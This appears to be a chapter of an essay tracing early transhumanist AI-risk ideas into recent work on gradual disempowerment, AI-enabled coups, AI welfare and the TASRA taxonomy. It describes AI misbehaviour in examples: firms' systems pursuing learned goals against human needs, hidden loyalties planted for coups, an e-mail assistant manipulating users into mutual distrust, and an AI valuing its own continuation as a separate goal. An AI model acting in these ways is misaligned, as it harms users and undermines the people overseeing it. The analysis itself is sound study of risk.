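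Bostrom's answer to the objection that life has been getting better for centuries was mostly about population. Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. That has been possible because people reproduce slowly and often want few children. Uploads could copy themselves immediately, and he thought their numbers might double in days. Even much slower growth would be ruinous. If the population doubled every month and the economy every year, after one year 4,096 times as many minds would share twice the output, and average income would fall to 1/2,048 of its former level.

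Bostrom doubted that play and art would survive as displays of fitness, like a peacock's tail. Future minds might not reproduce sexually, and an auditing firm could inspect a mind's abilities directly, much as lenders ask for bank statements and pay little attention to a Rolex. He claimed only that nobody had good grounds for confidence that this wouldn't happen.

Subscribers to SL4 discussed the essay, and one of them, Sebastian Hagen, wrote that turning himself into an "All-Work-And-No-Fun" mind might be among the first things he did after uploading. This alarmed Michael Wilson, who replied in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that Hagen was cheerfully willing to become a "paperclip optimiser". The paperclip maximizer is usually the result of a programmer's mistake, but here it is a person who has improved himself one step at a time.

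Neither of the main categories handled this problem well. A failure of Friendliness needs an AI that goes wrong, but in Bostrom's scenarios every participant may be doing what it set out to do. His scheme classed the problem as a whimper, which could happen only after a posthuman civilization had arrived, so it seemed to belong to the distant future. Bostrom and Wilson also both thought the answer would be a single power able to restrain competition, such as a friendly superintelligence. People who were already trying to build one had little reason to work on the problem separately.

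### From whimpers to gradual disempowerment

The concern reappeared, without uploads, in a story about ordinary companies in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies. Software firms sell a "management assistant" that gives good business advice, and managers soon let it run their staff. Companies that keep people in charge can't match the prices of those that don't, so nearly all of them either automate fully or go out of business. The automated firms in mining, construction, power, freight and manufacturing increasingly trade with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it.

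For a long time life improves, because goods are cheap and most people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay. But the firms pursue a mix of profit, size and status that their software learned by imitating business leaders. Once they no longer need customers, these goals give them no reason to leave people enough farmland, water or oxygen. By then people depend on the web of firms for their basic needs, so even a successful shutdown would mean decades of hardship.

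*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extended the argument from the economy to other systems that people rely on, including culture and the state. These systems serve people partly because they depend on people, for example as workers, voters and soldiers. That reason weakens if AI can fill these roles better. The paper argued that people could lose their influence without any single great advance in AI or any openly hostile AI, and that this loss could amount to an existential catastrophe.

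*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) had made a related distinction between "decisive" and "accumulative" risk. On the decisive view, which the philosopher Toby Ord has endorsed, an existential catastrophe is a single event. On the accumulative view, many smaller harms, of the kind usually called ethical or social, build up until society passes a critical threshold. The accumulative view would include much of what Bostrom's definition had excluded. Bostrom set aside harms from which humanity could recover, but several of these together might leave humanity unable to recover from the next one.

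The mechanism of harm matters a great deal. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path in which AI takes over paid work and people lose their income and can no longer afford to live. Social support could interrupt that path. It would do much less to prevent the production web disaster, which happens even though the people who lose out first are well paid.

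*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes these accounts for all assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because a society in serious trouble might not be able to keep building chip factories and power stations. The objection is stronger against Kasirzadeh's version, in which institutions become fragile, than against the production web, in which the machines can maintain their own supply chain. Neither side has much evidence yet on how far automation could go before it damaged the things it depends on.

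These accounts also propose different remedies. Bostrom looked to a singleton, whereas Kulveit and colleagues called for better data, international coordination, regulation and ways to strengthen human influence. If the loss of control is already under way and no superintelligence exists to stop it, people have to use existing institutions. Hibbard had argued for a similar approach in 2003, though for other reasons.

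### Rule by the owners

In one short paragraph in 2002, Bostrom wrote that if a small group controlled the first superintelligence, the future might reflect "only the idiosyncratic values" of its owners or designers. Elsewhere he noted that surveillance or mind control could protect a misguided world government from revolt, which would make an ordinary tyranny permanent.

Yudkowsky thought a well-designed AI would remove the danger. A Friendly AI would grow independent of its makers and refuse any request from a programmer that it would refuse from a stranger. He compared it to Martin Luther King, as opposed to a "lumbering robot" that takes orders. He also thought such an AI should be sent into the future only if what any one person could gain or lose from its remaining ambiguities was tiny compared with what everybody would gain, which would leave people little to fight over.

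This works only if the people who want power are using a Friendly AI. In a footnote, Yudkowsky imagined the day when an AI of nearly human ability first tells its employer, "go buy a tool-level AI, because I refuse to be part of this." He meant the line to show an AI with a conscience, but a would-be dictator could take the advice and buy the tool-level AI instead. Yudkowsky's reply to Hibbard was that anyone skilled enough to control a superintelligence would also be decent enough to share it. That argument didn't cover people who seize power with a weaker AI.

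Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar took up that possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research group Forethought. In the past, anyone who wanted to take over a country needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI that can replace them removes that check. The report describes three ways AI could make a coup possible. Leaders might replace staff with AI that is loyal only to them, somebody might build a hidden loyalty into systems that others later adopt, or a few people might have access to abilities that nobody else can match.

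A hidden loyalty would look much like the concealment in Yudkowsky's catalogue, except that a person would have put it there on purpose. Some of the same precautions would therefore help, such as records of an AI's reasoning that it can't alter, but only if somebody other than the plotters could read them. The flight recorder of 2001 was a tool for honest programmers who feared their AI, so it offers no protection if the programmers themselves are dishonest.

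Reducing one of these two risks can also increase the other. An AI that always obeys its owners is less likely to take over by itself, but it is ideal for owners who want to take over. An AI that follows its own conscience might refuse to join a coup, but nobody can overrule it if its conscience is faulty. Yudkowsky chose conscience because he expected the AI to become too powerful to command. For systems that people can still command, it is probably better to divide authority among several people and forbid the AI to help any of them get around the others.

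### The division of the gains

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky described the idea that the Singularity would be "kind only to the rich" as an "oft-raised" speculation, so others had evidently worried about it before he wrote. He dismissed it in a few lines, arguing that participation would be expensive only if the Singularity were slow and happened without a Friendly AI. In a hard takeoff, he argued, a Friendly superintelligence with nanotechnology could quickly provide for everyone and would not care how many "green pieces of paper" anyone owned.

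Yudkowsky's plan for equal shares accounted for population growth. If every new person were entitled to a fresh share of the Solar System, people who could copy themselves might impoverish humanity within three subjective seconds. He proposed dividing the available matter among the six billion people alive at the time and tracking ownership from then on. Anyone who wanted to create another person would first have to give them a minimum amount of matter, energy and computing power, perhaps enough to last until the end of the universe. This proposal, written three years before Bostrom's 2004 essay, directly answers the population problem in it. Yudkowsky also thought the Earth might go to "pedestrians", people who chose to stay human, if enough of them wanted it.

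The dismissal is sound if all of its conditions hold, but if takeoff is slow, or if the first powerful AIs work for companies, it gives no reason to expect equal shares. Yudkowsky's advice to companies reflected similar priorities. He conceded that a business might not want its data-mining system to argue with the chief executive that layoffs could be unfriendly, and suggested that commercial projects implement only the most useful tenth of Friendliness content. He mainly wanted their designs to be upgradeable later.

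A generation of lost wages would not have met Bostrom's definition either, unless it led to something permanent, because he listed even major global recessions as endurable.

The share of US national income that goes to workers has declined over the long run. Most of that decline came before language models were in wide use, so AI can't have been the main cause. But the decline shows that an economy can grow for decades while workers receive a smaller share of the income.

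This is closer to Finney's "social shear" and would not count as a catastrophe under any definition used on the lists. If AI adds to it a little each year, the transition will be the gradual kind to which Yudkowsky's answer did not apply.

### Minds that people might mistreat

Concern for artificial minds was respectable among transhumanists from early on. The Transhumanist Declaration of 1998 advocated "the well-being of all sentience" and included artificial intellects. This concern was one of Yudkowsky's main arguments for a Sysop, which would prevent any "hell polis", his name for a sealed-off tyranny that tortures conscious beings. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, a polis is a computer a few meters across that houses an entire society. Even if Earth became a refuge for ordinary humans, Yudkowsky expected the Sysop to keep an unobtrusive presence there, partly so that nobody could create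 "a tormentable AI on their home computer".

People had recognized the problem, and the proposed solution was again a Friendly superintelligence. This plan did not cover the years before a Sysop existed, when people would be building, testing and deleting early AIs. Yudkowsky wanted to check an AI's reliability with moral tests that "would have broken Gandhi". Anyone concerned with the AI's welfare would also want to know what the tests were like for it. His design partly addressed this concern because it did not use pain or pleasure, but nobody knows whether a mind can suffer without anything like human pain.

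In 2004, Bostrom thought it made no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, only whether it is conscious. On this view, the welfare of machines would in some cases matter as much as that of people. People see nothing wrong in closing down a corporation or erasing a piece of code, however complicated, because they assume that neither can feel anything. They could therefore make two very different mistakes with machines, either mistreating ones that can suffer or giving up the future to ones that can't experience it.

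On SL4 the same question became an argument about efficiency. Wilson held that subjective experience makes a mind slower and less rational, and that a mind designed without it would always outperform one with it. Jeff Medina had answered an earlier version of this claim by arguing that sighted people are no less fit than blind people, so engineering experience out of the mind would gain nothing. Wilson wanted to keep subjective experience despite its disadvantages. He wrote that if people gave moral weight to every system that pursues goals, a person would have the same rights as "a toaster with the same processing power."

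When Medina asked what this would mean for law, Wilson said that legal systems would vanish or change beyond recognition after the Singularity, and called the subject "an SL3- topic", meaning too elementary for SL4. The list's own standards clearly ruled out the question. People who expected the law to disappear considered legal protection for AIs too tame a topic, and nearly everyone else would have found the idea far too strange.

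Companies now have to decide such things while the law still exists. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave some of its models the ability to end a conversation with a persistently abusive user. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, and it added the feature as an easy precaution, without concluding that they suffer.

Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, objects to work on AI welfare because, he argues, AIs are not conscious and don't suffer. He also considers such work dangerous because it encourages people to believe that machines are conscious and campaign for their rights. The second objection depends largely on the first. If AIs could suffer, the campaigners would not be mistaken, and people would face a painful choice between their own interests and those of beings they had made.

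Yudkowsky's old design suggests another reason for caution. With Friendliness as its only supergoal, an AI would protect itself only when doing so helped people. An AI that also valued its own welfare as an end in itself would have a second supergoal, which could conflict with the first. But this argument is about what developers teach their models to want, and it doesn't justify treating a model cruelly.

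### Programs too limited to count

Yudkowsky limited the term "Friendly AI" to systems able to make "real-world plans in pursuit of goals". A program that scores loan applications or recognizes faces does not do this, so any harm it caused would be neither a failure of Friendliness nor an existential risk. He wrote that any given commercial system was unlikely to threaten humanity, "certainly not as of April 2001". This was true, but not threatening humanity is a very low standard for safety.

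A passage about Eurisko shows how this affected what people paid attention to. Yudkowsky thought Lenat had taken a tiny but real risk by switching the program on, because nobody knew that it could not improve itself into a superintelligence. He found it disturbing that apparently nobody had considered this, whereas the builders of the atomic bomb had at least calculated whether it might ignite the atmosphere. By this standard, an experimental program that scored its own rules of thumb deserved a safety review, but ordinary software that handled credit and medical records did not.

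Ordinary harms appear in both main texts, usually as problems that better technology would solve. Yudkowsky asked whether opponents of technology would be grateful when a Friendly AI at the advertising company DoubleClick refused to aim cigarette advertisements at people. He expected Friendly AIs to make political discussion less biased. He also thought that if programmers accidentally passed on their prejudices, the AI would test those beliefs once it matured, find them false and correct them.

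Bostrom also judged surveillance mainly by its effect on larger dangers. He included it among the technologies most worth promoting because it would make dangerous research easier to police. He admitted in a footnote that dictators could use it too, and favored the writer David Brin's proposal for "two-way transparency", under which citizens could watch the agencies that watch them.

A story by Critch and Russell shows what was wrong with the plan for removing prejudice by checking beliefs against evidence. Such checks cannot remove an error when the belief has helped to produce the evidence. In the story, scientists release a program that predicts things about people from public information. Employers use it to predict who is likely to be arrested within a year, and turn those people away. Some of those who can't find work steal to get by. The police use the same program to decide whom to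 investigate, so they arrest more of these people, and news of the arrests becomes further data. An AI that tested its original belief against the facts would now find it confirmed.

No one in the story intends any harm, and the program has no goals or plans and needs no more intelligence than a good statistical model. The paper then describes a real case, the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse that damage. Problems of this kind mostly returned as topics in "AI ethics", a field with its own researchers and journals, and Kasirzadeh's accumulative view is one of several attempts to connect that field with existential risk.

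### The five concerns in a recent taxonomy

*TASRA* is a useful test of how far the old gaps have closed, because it is meant to cover every case. Critch and Russell borrowed a method from safety engineering. They started with the condition that AI causes harm on the scale of a society, then asked yes-or-no questions about the people who created the AI: whether they were a unified group, expected a major effect on society, anticipated a substantial risk, intended harm, and were acting for a state. The answers place each case in one of six categories.

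| Type | Who made the AI | Example | Closest early idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No unified group | The production web | Bostrom's evolutionary whimper |
| Bigger than expected | People who expected little effect | A popular chatbot persuades groups of friends to quit their jobs | Autonomic blindness |
| Worse than expected | People who expected a benefit | An e-mail assistant learns to make its users distrust each other | Failure of Friendliness |
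| Willful indifference | People who foresaw harm and went ahead | A company's tests find that it grows by causing problems only it can solve | Hibbard's profit-seeking companies |
| Criminal weaponization | Criminals | A program for delivery drones carries explosives | Bostrom's terrorists, who used germs and nanotechnology |
| State weaponization | Governments | Armed drones kill large numbers of people | Hibbard's power-seeking governments |

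Most of Yudkowsky's catalogue would go into the third row. The e-mail assistant is a good modern example. It learns from how often users accept its suggestions, and users accept more when it makes them nervous, so it teaches a large part of the population to expect offense. Its makers wanted to benefit users but measured how much they used it. Yudkowsky would have recognized the mistake, but his remedy was an AI that understands what its makers meant, and this assistant is far too simple for that.

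The chatbot in the second row advises people to get some distance from whatever is causing them stress, which is not unusual in any one conversation. The advice becomes a problem when more than half of people in their twenties use the chatbot, because whole groups of friends receive it and encourage each other to act on it. Critch and Russell want systems to take account of how many copies of them are running, since a million simultaneous recommendations to visit Central Park would do harm that a single one would not. The 2001 catalogue described a similar problem of many small decisions adding up, but within a single machine, where random checks might catch it. In the chatbot example, the decisions are spread across separate conversations, and their effect is visible only in society as a whole.

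The gradual loss of human control now appears near the top of the tree. So do ordinary harms, because the paper counts injustice, misinformation and election interference among the things that weaken a civilization's ability to survive. The paper also proposes remedies that the lists mostly neglected or opposed. Regulators would test algorithms as they now test food and drugs, and an institution would monitor the whole automated economy to see whether people could still shut it down.

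The categories only partly cover how the gains from AI are divided. Unemployment appears in several of the stories. In the chatbot story it is part of the final harm, but in the others it is a step toward something worse, such as crime or dependence on machines. If everyone were safe but a few people owned nearly everything, that would not obviously count as harm under any of the categories.

Coups also fit the categories badly. State weaponization includes civil war and law enforcement, but people plotting to seize a government are criminals until they succeed, when they become the state. The questions also concern the intentions of the AI's creators, while a coup could use a system that someone else built for honest purposes. The drone example has the same problem because the drone's programmers wanted to deliver parcels. A strict reading of the questions would therefore put it under "bigger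 than expected", along with other products that people put to unforeseen uses.

The tree leaves out the welfare of AIs. It is exhaustive only for cases that meet its opening condition, which is harm to human society. If a company created a billion suffering minds without harming human society, the case would fall outside the tree, and its questions about who was responsible would not apply.
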